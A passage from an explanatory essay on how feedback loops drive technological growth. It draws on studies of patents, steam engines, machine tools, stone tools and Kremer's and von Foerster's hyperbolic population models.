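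The circuits depended on useful intermediate steps. A full adder adds two binary digits and a digit carried over from the previous column, and larger adders combine several full adders. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder from the short list of needs, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. The parts for one were still available, but the program's rules no longer favored keeping the half-finished circuits that lead to it. Replacing the intermediate needs with random functions of the same size worked less well too.

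This is the simulation's most instructive result because it adds a condition that the adjacent-possible equation lacks. Combining parts leads to complicated technologies only if enough of the intermediate steps are useful in themselves. The bicycle and the glider met that condition, since people wanted them before there were cars or aeroplanes. In the simulation, though, the researchers wrote the list of needs knowing that the difficult circuits consist of simpler ones in regular patterns.

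New circuits did arrive in clusters. Soon after the program found a circuit for OR (which outputs 1 if any input is 1), it found versions with three, four and five inputs. But explosive growth was impossible under the rules. Each step ended as soon as the program found one useful circuit or used up its trials, so the stock could grow by at most one circuit per step, however many combinations were possible.

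### Recombination in patents and drugs

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) looks for recombination in US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners label the new features of each invention with one or more of about 161,000 technology codes. The paper treats these codes as parts and finds that 77 per cent of patents combine at least two. The share with only one code has fallen from nearly half in the 19th century to about 12 per cent.

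The numbers of patents, codes and combinations of codes all grew exponentially until about 1870. After that, new codes became much rarer, but patents and new combinations kept growing together. Inventors evidently did not need a steady supply of new parts to keep finding new combinations. Over nearly two centuries, about 60% of patents introduced a new combination, and the rest reused an old one.

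The slowdown in new codes may partly reflect how examiners assign them. When examiners create a code, they also apply it to every earlier patent that fits, so a category they recognised only recently can appear to be a century old. The steady 60 per cent does not show that a growing stock of parts speeds up invention. A patent can introduce at most one new combination, so any acceleration would have to appear in the number of patents, which also depends on patent law and how many people are inventing.

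Inventors also search selectively. Youn and colleagues find that a few codes and combinations occur very often and that the 40 per cent reuse is far more than chance would produce. About half of patents with several codes now draw all of them from a single broad class of technology, up from 30 per cent in the decades after the Second World War.

The parts of a drug are more clearly defined, because chemists can break a molecule down into standard groups of atoms. Teng's *Innovation through Recombination* (2025) applies this approach to patented anti-allergy drugs. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79 per cent combined known groups in new ways and 13 per cent introduced a new group, a share that has been falling. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with new groups brought a larger rise in the company's share price and received more citations from later patents, so the share of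 drugs with new groups understates what those groups contribute. In Teng's model of the industry, removing recombination cuts growth by 80 per cent in the short run and eventually stops it, but that result depends on the assumption that new groups keep getting harder to find.

### Testing as the limit

Youn and colleagues' 161,000 codes can form about 13 billion pairs. The US patent office had granted roughly eight million patents by 2010, or one for every 1,600 pairs, even without counting larger combinations. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, argues that this kind of gap limits growth, because potential ideas are abundant but the capacity to turn them into something usable is scarce. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on combinatorial models, retells Weitzman's example of Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison had to try thousands of materials with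 the rest of his design to find out which would work.

Suppose a laboratory can test 100 pairs of parts a year and 5 per cent of them work. With 10 parts, it can test all 45 pairs in under six months. With 40 parts, the 780 pairs would take nearly eight years. Each year's five successes also add about 200 pairs, twice as many as the lab can test. From then on it produces five inventions a year, however large the stock of parts becomes. The elasticity of additions with respect to the stock has dropped from about 2 to 0, and the stock grows linearly.

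In Weitzman's model, the capacity for testing grows with the economy because a constant share of output pays for research and development. Growth then settles at a steady exponential rate instead of exploding. Weitzman's model seems to describe modern invention much better than the adjacent-possible equation, in which every combination is tested at every step without using any resources. Cortês and colleagues mention a possible version in which the number of inventors limits testing, but leave it for later work.

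If testing limits the pace of invention, people can invent faster by running more tests, making them cheaper or choosing better candidates. Drug companies already use automated screening to assess up to millions of molecules. The few that pass must still go through laboratory studies, clinical trials and regulatory review, so speeding up one test can just move the bottleneck to the next. Choosing better candidates saves work at every stage, and Teng suggests that experience with particular chemical groups helps firms do this. If most innovation is recombination, he argues, policy should favour spreading knowledge and tools that widen the search, including AI.

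### Does technology keep getting more complex?

Steel and colleagues assume that goods become more complex as they become more numerous, because each new one combines features of several others. They point to the path from stone scrapers to the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station. Vaesen and Houkes (2017), in *Complexity and technological evolution*, object that writers on cultural evolution usually support this claim with a few striking examples. A proper test would compare the complexity of ancestors and descendants in a representative sample of technologies, but few datasets trace descent, and there is no agreed family tree to sample from.

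There is also no agreed measure of complexity. Vaesen and Houkes list nine definitions, including the number of different parts, the difficulty of learning a skill, and the length of the shortest full description. These can give different results. For example, an automatic gearbox has more parts than a manual one but is simpler to use, and a spear point made of antler can have as many parts as one made of stone but be easier to make. Vaesen and Houkes conclude that the evidence is too limited to establish a general rise in complexity or to rule one out.

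The growing number of codes per US patent is one such measurement, but it uses one definition, covers one country, and the codes describe only the new features of each invention. In Arthur and Polak's simulation, simpler circuits often replaced ones with needless parts, and the number of circuits in use sometimes fell. The objection weakens the adjacent-possible equation less than the history presented with it, because the equation requires only that the number of usable parts grows.

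### Harnessing new natural phenomena

Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, says that technologies also capture newly discovered natural phenomena, which supply further building blocks that do not come from combining older inventions. Derex thinks technology can keep improving indefinitely because of these discoveries. People can sharpen a wooden spear only until its tip becomes too fragile. Hardening the tip with heat raises that limit and allows further small improvements. The laboratory wheels likewise stopped improving because participants could adjust only two physical effects.

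Existing technologies help people find new phenomena. Derex suggests that early humans who carried fire around to clear land would have had more chances to notice that it also softens food, hardens wood and makes some stones easier to flake. This is another feedback loop, but its strength depends on which phenomena exist to be found as well as on how many tools people already have.

People can also discover a phenomenon long before they have the technologies that make it useful. The ancient Greeks knew that rubbed amber attracts light materials, but electricity remained a curiosity until people had learned to harness many other effects. Adding electricity to a list of Greek technologies would have created dozens of new possible pairs, none of which would have produced an electric machine.

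## Engines and machine tools that help build better ones

A new part gives inventors more combinations to try, but some machines also make it easier to build better versions of themselves. Steam engines did this indirectly by making coal and iron cheaper. Machine tools, powered machines that cut metal into parts, do it more directly, because an accurate lathe can cut accurate parts for another lathe. Historians and economists have gathered enough figures on both to show how much acceleration they produced.

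### Coal, iron and steam

By the early 18th century, many British coal mines went below the water table, and flooding was becoming an acute problem. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 could pump the water out. *Technological Transformations and Long Waves* (Ayres, 1989) counts about 60 of these engines in Britain by 1733 and some 300 more by 1781.

Drier mines produced more coal, which could replace scarce charcoal in ironmaking once ironmasters had learned to bake it into coke. Coke furnaces had to be larger and hotter, so they needed stronger air pumps than most waterwheels could drive. In 1776 the ironmaster John Wilkinson drove his air pump with one of the first two steam engines that James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton sold. The other went to a coal mine. Wilkinson also became the recommended supplier of cylinders for their engines, so his engine probably helped to make the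 iron for later engines.

The links grew stronger over the following decades. Henry Cort's process of 1783–84 made wrought iron with coal instead of charcoal, and steam-driven rollers shaped it about 15 times faster than hammers had. Britain had imported two thirds of its iron in 1750 but was a major exporter by 1814. In 1828 ironmasters began to preheat the air for their furnaces, which cut the fuel needed for a ton of iron by about two thirds. Ayres suspects that without this saving, the mines could not have supplied enough coal for the railway boom of the 1830s and 1840s.

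Locomotives were also first used regularly at mines, because a colliery had cheap fuel and heavy loads to move along a fixed route. The brittle cast-iron track that had broken under Trevithick's locomotives remained a problem until 1820, when an ironworks found a way to roll rails from wrought iron. These cost about twice as much but lasted much longer. Mine owners became the leading users of the early railways and the leading investors in them, and many of the lines linked pits to ports.

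The pace of improvement depended on more than engineering. Watt's engine was too heavy to put on wheels. High-pressure steam allows a smaller engine, but Watt opposed it, and his patent ran until 1800. Ayres cites a conjecture by the historian T. S. Ashton that this may have delayed the railway by a generation.

If the loop was strong, engines should have become cheaper, as iron did. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) gives the costs without adjusting for inflation.

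| Year | Steam power in Britain (horsepower) | Cost of buying one horsepower | Yearly cost of one horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | £42 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | £56 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | £60 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | £25 | £8.0 |
| 1907–10 | 9,659,000 | £15 | £4.0 |

The yearly cost covers coal, labour, interest and depreciation. The 1760 costs are for a Newcomen engine at a mine and the rest are for a textile mill, so the rise in purchase cost between 1760 and 1800 partly reflects a more elaborate machine. But the purchase cost rose again between 1800 and 1830, even though iron was getting much cheaper and general prices were falling. For more than a century after Newcomen, Britain gained many more engines through the loop, but they did not become cheaper to buy. The purchase cost and the yearly cost both fell steeply only after 1830.

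### What made engines more efficient

In *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, Lienhard (1979) tracks the thermal efficiency of steam engines, the share of the fuel's heat that an engine turns into useful work.

| Engine | Date | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines | 1718–67 | 0.63% |
| Newcomen engine redesigned by John Smeaton | 1775 | 1.08% |
| Watt's double-acting engine | 1784 | 2.24% |
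| The same engine with early cut-off | 1784 | 3.01% |
| Watt's engine at Truro, Cornwall | 1792 | 3.74% |
| Level reached within Watt's lifetime | 1819 | 5.67% |
| Engine at a Cornish mine | 1835 | 12.7% |
| Alban's engine | 1843 | 14.23% |

Smeaton made the first reliable measurements of Newcomen engines in 1767. He then redesigned the engine and raised its efficiency by about 70 per cent without changing its basic principle. The engine let steam into its cylinder and then sprayed in cold water. The steam condensed, leaving a partial vacuum, and outside air pressure pushed the piston down. This wasted heat, because the next charge of steam had to reheat the cylinder. In 1769 Watt invented a separate condenser, a second vessel in which the steam could condense while the cylinder stayed hot.

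Watt estimated that the condenser alone would only halve a Newcomen engine's coal consumption, and Smeaton nearly managed that without one. Yet Watt's engines burned as little as 7.5 lb of coal per horsepower-hour (the work one horsepower does in an hour), less than half as much as Smeaton's best. Ayres credits much of the difference to a machine that Wilkinson invented for boring cylinders. A piston leaks if its cylinder is not round, and Boulton claimed that Wilkinson could bore a 50-inch cylinder to within the thickness of an old shilling.

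Watt saved more coal by cutting off the steam early in each stroke and letting the steam already in the cylinder expand and push the piston the rest of the way. This gave about a third more work from the same fuel. High-pressure engines extended the saving, because steam that starts at a higher pressure can expand more. According to Crafts, Cornish tin mines used these engines early in the 19th century because coal was very expensive there. High pressure was not worth the cost for textile mills until a better boiler became available in the early 1840s. The theory of heat that explained the saving came after 1850, so engineers had achieved most of the gains in the table without it.

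Lienhard fits his figures with a line on which efficiency grows by a factor of 2.5 every thirty years, doubling about every 23 years. The figures stay close to the line until about 1850, when engines began to approach the limits set by materials and thermodynamics. By this measure, a century of feedback between engines, coal and iron produced roughly exponential growth without lasting acceleration. Growth was less regular from one entry to the next. Efficiency more than tripled between 1775 and 1792, rose by only half in the next 27 years, and then more than doubled in the 16 after that. The first entry covers half a century of engines, and if Newcomen's design hardly improved in that time, growth did speed up once, in Smeaton's day.

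The later entries describe exceptional engines. Crafts estimates that high-pressure engines in the mid-19th century used about 5 lb of coal per horsepower-hour. That is an efficiency of just under 4 per cent, about the same as Watt's Truro engine reached in 1792.

### Machine tools that make machine tools

Most 18th-century machines were still wooden, often including the gears and axles. Clockmakers and instrument makers had lathes for brass and wood, but these were not rigid enough to cut iron accurately. Wilkinson's boring machine was the first of a series of tools rigid enough to do so, and Henry Maudslay built the first practical engine lathe in 1797. By 1830 engineers had developed nearly every major type of machine tool. Ayres argues that railways and fully mechanised cotton mills could not have come much earlier, because nobody could have made the necessary iron parts in large numbers.

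A lathe turns a workpiece against a cutting tool. On an engine lathe, a long screw can move the tool along the workpiece, so errors in the screw limit the accuracy of whatever the lathe makes, including screws for other lathes. A lathe that copied its own screw would copy the errors too, so using lathes to make lathes produces better ones only if somebody finds and corrects the errors. The frame also has to hold the tool steady, and toolmakers began to use cast iron for this in the first decade of the 19th century, after steam power had helped make iron cheaper.

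Other industries could use the same equipment. By the early 1800s, workshops that had opened to build steam engines were also making threshing machines, according to the Roots of Progress essay on slow progress.

Machining became much faster in the 20th century. In *Future Trends in Factory Automation*, Ayres (1987) cites a standard turned part that would have taken 105 minutes to machine in 1900 and less than one minute in 1975, which means that machining speed doubled about every 11 years. His later study charts a similar series for a steel axle and marks when each harder cutting material arrived.

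Much of the drop came from increases in the maximum cutting speed. According to Ayres, this speed rose by about 70 per cent from 1900 to 1915 with new tool steels, by about another 70 per cent from 1915 to 1925 with tungsten carbide, and at least tenfold from 1925 to 1975. The doubling times are roughly 20, 13 and 15 years, so cutting speed shows no sustained acceleration either. The dates of the middle period are doubtful, because American Machinist's *60 years of challenge and change* reports that the German firm Krupp developed a carbide for cutting tools in 1928.

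Two economists who studied catalogues of machine tools found that the productivity of a tool with given characteristics had fallen by about 2 per cent a year since the 1890s. Yet by another account, one operator with a lathe in 1950 could match the output of 30 lathes and 50 operators in 1890. Ayres thinks the improvement most likely came from harder cutting edges, which worked faster and needed changing less often, and not from the machines that held them. If he is right, better machine tools owed more to metallurgy than to earlier machine tools. Some of the help came from distant fields. The electric furnace made it possible to produce silicon carbide, an extremely hard abrasive, from 1891. By 1900 fast grinding machines were using such abrasives, and within a few years carmakers were grinding crankshafts and cylinders on them.

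Faster cutting also saves only a limited amount of time. Ayres reports that in a typical workshop making parts in small numbers, each machine is attended for only about 20 per cent of the time and cuts metal for only 6 per cent of the time. Setting up, loading and measuring take up most of the other 14 per cent. Even if cutting took no time at all, output per attended hour would rise by only about 43 per cent. The elasticity of output with respect to cutting speed is therefore about 0.3, and it shrinks as cutting gets faster. A machine shop that makes parts for better machine tools faces the same limit.

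### Power, weight and thresholds

Steady improvement in engines can suddenly make a new kind of vehicle possible. From Cugnot's steam carriage onwards, people who wanted to build road vehicles lacked an engine with enough power for its weight. Ayres estimates, with hindsight, that the engine had to weigh no more than about 100 lb per horsepower, and that cars became truly practical only at around 15 lb.

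| Engine | Date | Power (horsepower) | Weight (lb) | Weight per horsepower (lb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Otto's stationary gas engine | 1876 | 3 | 1,500 | 500 |
| Daimler and Maybach's car engine | 1885 | 1.5 | 110 | 73 |
| Mercedes car engine | 1901 | 35 | 475 | 14 |
| Manly's engine for Langley's aircraft | 1903 | 52 | 150 | 3 |

At Otto's ratio of weight to power, a five-horsepower engine would weigh 2,500 lb, far too much for a light carriage. It would weigh 500 lb at 100 lb per horsepower, and 75 lb at 15 lb per horsepower. Between 1876 and 1901, the weight per horsepower halved about every five years. Nothing special happened to engines as they passed 100 lb per horsepower, but Benz's car appeared within a year of Daimler and Maybach's engine. Nothing special happened at 15 lb either, but American factories went from building 4,192 motor vehicles in 1900 to 181,000 in 1910.

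A list of inventions records only when an engine crosses such a threshold, so steady progress looks like a leap. If several technologies improve at constant rates and happen to reach their thresholds within a few years of one another, the milestones will cluster even though none of them has sped up.

Thresholds can also hold back the research needed to reach them. An engine that improves from 400 lb per horsepower to 200 is still too heavy for a car, so the gain helps only the next researcher. Ayres expects investment to stay low until the goal is close. The internal combustion engine got through this stage because small workshops all over Europe bought Otto's engine, which they did not need to move. Their purchases funded the development of the car engine before there were any cars.

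A single number makes the threshold for road vehicles look sharper than it was. Lienhard lists a steam car that reached at least 32 miles an hour in 1831, and Ayres notes that steam cars dominated motor racing as late as 1906. A vehicle also needs much more than a light engine. Manly's engine had by far the best ratio in the table, but the aircraft it powered fell into the Potomac.

### How much steam added to British growth

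Crafts estimated steam's effect on the whole economy using growth accounting, which divides the growth in output per worker among its sources. Steam adds to output per worker when each worker has more steam power to use and when steam power gets cheaper.

The first contribution is the growth rate of steam power per worker multiplied by the share of national income that goes to steam engine owners. From 1800 to 1830, steam power per worker grew by 3.9 per cent a year, but the owners' share of income was only 0.4 per cent. The contribution was therefore 3.9 × 0.004, or about 0.02 percentage points a year.

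For the second, Crafts calculated how much money cheaper steam power saved. Between 1870 and 1910, the yearly cost of one horsepower fell by £3.9 after inflation. Multiplied by 9.66 million horsepower, that is a saving of nearly £38 million, or 1.84 per cent of national output. Spread over forty years, it comes to about 0.05 points a year. He made similar calculations for railways, with these results:

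| Period | Stationary engines (points a year) | Railways (points a year) | Total (points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Before 1830, steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth, although engineers had been improving the engine for more than a century. Steam power had been doubling about every 14 years since 1760, but it started from so little that it only caught up with water power in 1830. At that point, steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital. A feedback loop can multiply the output of a few industries many times over and still barely affect the whole economy if those industries are a small part of it.

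Steam's contribution rose sharply after 1830, and Crafts thinks it explains part of the mid-century acceleration in British productivity. But even at its peak it was only 0.38 percentage points, when the economy was growing by about 2.4 per cent a year. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004), the published version of the study, dates the peak to about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The contribution then fell by almost half, as railway investment subsided and railway productivity grew more slowly.

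Ayres thinks calculations of this kind miss the point. He is criticising an earlier one by the historian Nick von Tunzelmann, who asked how much more British industry would have spent on coal if it had kept to older engines. Ayres reports the answer as a quarter of a per cent of growth a year between 1780 and 1830, though his own earlier paper gives it as a tenth of a per cent. The question assumes older engines could have done the same work, but a Newcomen engine could only pump, so some factory owners used one to lift water back to the top of a waterwheel. Watt's later engines could drive rolling mills, spinning machines and printing presses directly, in places with no suitable river.

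That criticism is fair, and it also applies to Crafts's figures, which leave out spillovers, the gains that steam made possible in other industries without the engines' owners being paid for them. Crafts says his figures do not show how fast Britain would have grown without steam. But he gives reasons to think that spillovers were small before 1850. Inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, and canals had already let Birmingham and Manchester grow into industrial centres. After 1850 the spillovers may have been much larger, which would make steam's late peak even more pronounced. Ayres also accepts that steam had a vastly greater economic effect after 1825, so he and Crafts disagree mainly about the size of the effect and much less about its timing.

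Computers and telecommunications had a larger effect than steam, and sooner. Using the same method, Crafts estimates that they contributed 0.68 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. He attributes slightly under 0.2 points of this to price statistics that adjust for improvements in computing power, an adjustment he could not fully make for steam. The remaining half a point is still larger than steam's contribution in its best two decades.

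## Population, ideas and growth over the very long run

Every technology described so far needed people to improve it, and the world's population has grown from about a million people 300,000 years ago to more than eight billion today. More people can have more ideas for improving technology, and better technology can feed more people. Economists have used this loop to explain why growth sped up over human history, and some have extended the trend into the future. Stone tools, which have the longest record of any technology, show how slow progress was when there were few people.

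### Three million years of stone tools

One measure of a stone toolmaker's efficiency is the length of sharp edge produced per gram of stone. *Identifying Major Transitions in the Evolution of Lithic Cutting Edge Production Rates* (Muller and Clarkson, 2016) compared eight techniques. Two modern stoneworkers, one with about twenty years of experience and one with only a few, broke up 44 blocks of the same flint. The researchers measured the edges of all 5,930 flakes larger than 2 cm.

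| Technique | How it works | First known period | Edge per gram (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar | Strike a stone that rests on an anvil | Oldowan | 10.4 |
| Multiplatform | Strike flakes from any suitable surface | Oldowan | 16.9 |
| Discoidal | Strike flakes from both faces, all around the rim | Oldowan | 17.7 |
| Biface | Thin both faces into a leaf shape | Middle Palaeolithic | 19.4 |
| Levallois | Shape the block first to control the later flakes | Middle Palaeolithic | 21.8 |
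| Prismatic blade | Strike long, narrow flakes along a ridge | Middle Palaeolithic | 22.5 |
| Punch blade | Hammer on a punch placed at the block's edge | Upper Palaeolithic or later | 23.0 |
| Pressure blade | Press the blades off without a blow | Upper Palaeolithic or later | 25.5 |

The average length of cutting edge per gram of stone rose from 16.1 mm in the Oldowan, which began about 2.6 million years ago, to 21.2 mm in the Middle Palaeolithic (from about 300,000 years ago) and 24.2 mm in the Upper Palaeolithic (from about 50,000 years ago). The first increase is too large to be explained by chance, but the second is not. No single technique was reliably better than any other, so any gains probably came gradually.

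Archaeologists had expected a clear gain at the start of the Upper Palaeolithic, which many regarded as a revolution caused by blades. But people were already making blades well before then. The expert also got 26.1 mm per gram from prismatic blades, slightly more than from either of the later techniques. Blades were efficient because they are thin and narrow, and their length made very little difference.

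Real tools from southern Jordan show a delay as well. Kadowaki, Wakano and colleagues (2024), in *Delayed increase in stone tool cutting-edge productivity at the Middle-Upper Paleolithic transition*, measured more than 5,000 pieces from five rock shelters. Cutting edge per gram of stone was lowest at the beginning of the Upper Palaeolithic, when blades had become more common but were still large. It rose later, as toolmakers turned to much smaller blades. The early makers were not necessarily less capable, because a large flake lasts longer with repeated resharpening.

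Edge per gram rose about two and a half times from the first technique in the table to the last, over roughly 2.6 million years. That is a doubling time of about two million years. The true doubling time may be longer, because the bipolar blocks were much smaller than the others.

Toolmaking methods changed more than the tools' edges did. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, compared ancient toolmaking sequences with a baseline of what is possible without cumulative culture. The baseline came from tools made by other primates and from experiments in which beginners chipped stone or flakes came off at random. Their data paper, *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, records which of 33 possible procedures each technology used.

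| Period | Steps in a toolmaking sequence |
|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 2–4 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 |
| Since 600,000 years ago | 5–18 |

The first row comes from ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back more than half a million*. The other two rows come from ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), which gives 1 to 6 steps for the first period. That seems to be the range of the baseline. Sequences became clearly more complex than the baseline only after about 600,000 years ago. The longest sequence grew by three steps between the first period and the second, and by eleven between the second and the third.

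This apparent acceleration is in the most elaborate methods. The simplest methods in the last period took only five steps, and the longest sequence in any period depends partly on how many tools survive. Vaesen and Houkes asked for tests that follow one technology from ancestor to descendant, which these counts do not do.

Before the increase, people seem to have kept using the basic technique for a very long time without adding much to it. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for breaks in the record of 91 dated Oldowan sites in Africa. The four largest gaps last between 90,000 and 180,000 years, and none is surprisingly long given how the other sites are spaced. Together with earlier work, this suggests continuous toolmaking from 3.3 to 1.5 million years ago. The test cannot distinguish unbroken teaching from repeated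 forgetting and reinvention, although the researchers consider teaching and copying more likely. If they are right, people can pass on a technology for more than a million years with hardly any cumulative improvement.

Better teaching may have helped to end the standstill. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission in the human*, assessed how people would have had to pass on 103 cultural traits. They conclude that by at least 600,000 years ago, about when the step counts begin to rise, people could explain things openly, perhaps with gestures and words. They acknowledge that archaeologists may misjudge how hard an ancient skill was to learn.

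Population size probably mattered too. *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* argues that small, isolated societies rarely come up with useful inventions and tend to lose complicated technologies by chance. Larger populations have more inventors and are less likely to lose what they know.

### Kremer's model

An idea takes the same effort to invent however many people use it. If a million people can produce one useful idea a year, two million can produce two, and all of them can use both. Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) combines this with Thomas Malthus's argument that population grows until it reaches the limit of what technology can support.

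The model begins with output, Y, which depends on the level of technology, A, and the population, P. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before:

Y = A × Pᵅ, with α less than 1

Income per person is therefore A × Pᵅ⁻¹, which falls as the population rises. Whenever income is above the level at which population stays constant, y*, the population grows and brings income back down. Setting income equal to y* gives the population that a given technology can support:

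P = (A / y*)^(1/(1−α))

If α is two thirds, the exponent is 3, so technology that is 1 per cent better supports about 3 per cent more people. More generally, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology.

The other half of the loop is invention. Each person has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the population:

Ȧ/A = g × P

Here g is research productivity per person. Multiplying this growth rate by 1/(1−α) gives the growth rate of the population, gP/(1−α). With k standing for g/(1−α), the growth rate is kP, so the number of people added each year is

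dP/dt = kP²

This is hyperbolic growth, and its solution is P = 1/(k(T − t)), where T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The time left before T is 1/(kP) years, which halves whenever the population doubles, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

Kremer's population figures follow this rule surprisingly well from AD 1 to 1990. The dates below come from interpolating between his estimates, except the last, which falls just after his table ends.

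| Population | Approximate dates | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 170 to 340 million | AD 1–1150 | 1,150 |
| 340 to 680 million | 1150–1730 | 580 |
| 680 million to 1.36 billion | 1730–1880 | 150 |
| 1.36 to 2.72 billion | 1880–1954 | 75 |
| 2.72 to 5.44 billion | 1954–1991 | 37 |

Kremer tested the rule on population estimates going back to one million BC. On average, population growth was about half a percentage point a year faster for each additional billion people. If technology had improved at a constant rate regardless of population, growth would not have risen with population size.

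In this model, people are essential to the acceleration. If the population stayed fixed, technology would grow at the constant rate gP, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kremer also considers a more general equation:

Ȧ = g × P^ψ × A^φ

φ is the elasticity of additions to technology with respect to the existing stock, and ψ is the elasticity with respect to population. He combines the long-run population record with modern growth of about 2 per cent a year in technology and 1 per cent in population, and gets φ = 0.4 and ψ = 1.2. With φ at 0.4, existing technology helps further invention too weakly to sustain acceleration by itself, so growth would keep slowing if population were fixed. On these figures, technology accelerated because it supported a growing number of inventors.

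### Lands that the sea cut off

If larger populations invent more, then among populations isolated from each other, the larger ones should develop more advanced technology. Comparing modern countries cannot test this, because they share inventions. Belgium, for example, uses technology invented all over the world. Around 10,000 BC, however, rising seas after the last ice age flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world and nearly ended contact between them. Kremer compares the technology these regions had in about 1500, when contact was resuming.

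| Region | Land (million km²) | Population (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.02–0.07 |

The Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars, followed by Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or stone tools with handles, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which has about 680 square kilometres of land, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

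If land area had nothing to do with technology, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, or one time in 120 with Flinders Island included. But a larger landmass also tends to have more varied climates and more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so the order alone cannot show that the number of inventors made the difference.

Kremer also used the model to predict population densities. He gave every region the same density in 10,000 BC, about 0.031 people per square kilometre, and chose k so that the Old World would reach 4.85 by 1500. The model predicts 0.034 for Australia and 0.031 for Tasmania, both close to the starting density and fairly close to the estimates. For the Americas it predicts only 0.056, less than a sixth of the estimated density. The k he chose is also about six times as large as the one implied by the historical population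 figures. He suggests several reasons, including differences in land quality and the very limited contact across the Sahara, which he counts as part of the Old World. The test supports the idea that larger populations make faster progress, but not the exact equation.

### The population forecast for November 2026

The most famous use of the hyperbolic curve is more than thirty years older than Kremer's model. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois, who were electrical engineers, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They argued that people who communicate can cooperate against the hazards of nature, so population growth might speed up as the population rises. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and obtained

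N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the curve P = 1/(k(T − t)). The denominator reaches zero 87 per cent of the way through 2026, which gives the date of 13 November. The statistical margin of error was about five and a half years either way.

The engineers noted that the forecast would have changed little over the centuries. With the data available in their own times, Napoleon could have predicted the date to within 30 years and Charlemagne to within 300. The engineers probably didn't expect the population to become infinite. Kremer thinks they were joking about the date, and Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe it. Their practical concern was birth control, and they calculated that birth rates would have to fall by about half to keep the population constant.

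For several decades after 1960, the population grew slightly faster than the formula predicted.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

Umpleby's 1987 article was titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that population was still ahead in 1994. It fell below the formula's prediction soon afterwards, and *End of the world in 2026?* dates the escape from doomsday to around 2000. In early October 2026, five weeks before the doomsday date, the formula gives well over a trillion people, while the actual population is about 8.3 billion.

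The formula matched world population for more than thirty years after its publication, as well as for the earlier centuries used to fit it. It eventually failed because it included nothing that would slow growth. Growth started to slow about thirty years before the total fell below the curve, so the total alone did not reveal the change until then. On Kremer's figures, the growth rate peaked at 2.02 per cent a year in the 1960s and was 1.81 per cent in the 1980s, whereas the formula required it to keep rising.

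### How falling birth rates broke the loop

In Kremer's simple model, population adjusts immediately to better technology, so nobody stays richer for long. This is a reasonable approximation when technology improves very slowly. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) describes thousands of years in which technology and population grew but average living standards hardly rose.

But there is a limit to how fast people can have children. If better technology could support 0.1 per cent more people each year, the population would easily keep up, and income per person would stay near its old level. At 6 per cent, the population would fall behind, and income per person would rise. The loop makes technological progress faster and faster, so the population has to fall behind eventually.

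At low incomes, a rise in income usually means that fewer children die and the population grows faster. At high incomes, families have fewer children. Economists have suggested several reasons, including more education and higher wages, which mean that parents give up more income for the time they spend raising children. In Kremer's fuller model, population growth speeds up at first, peaks when income passes a certain level, and then declines. Rising income is enough to end hyperbolic growth in this model, even without famine or overcrowding.

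After this point, technology still depends on people, but extra technology no longer produces extra people. Technology's growth rate can keep rising for a while because the population is still growing. If φ is below 1, that rate eventually becomes proportional to population growth, and if the population stops growing, technological growth gradually slows. Societies can delay this by moving more people into research, but only until they run out of people to move. Alexander's *1960* (2019) argues that the slowdown in population growth ended the trend toward infinite growth, and that AI might restore the feedback loop by letting money buy researchers.

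### One smooth curve or several jumps

As an alternative to a hyperbolic curve, Hanson (2000) described long-run acceleration in world output as a sequence of exponential growth modes, each with its own doubling time. Output doubled about every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. The industrial figure comes from a fitted curve and implies growth of more than 11 per cent a year, much faster than the world economy has grown over any long period.

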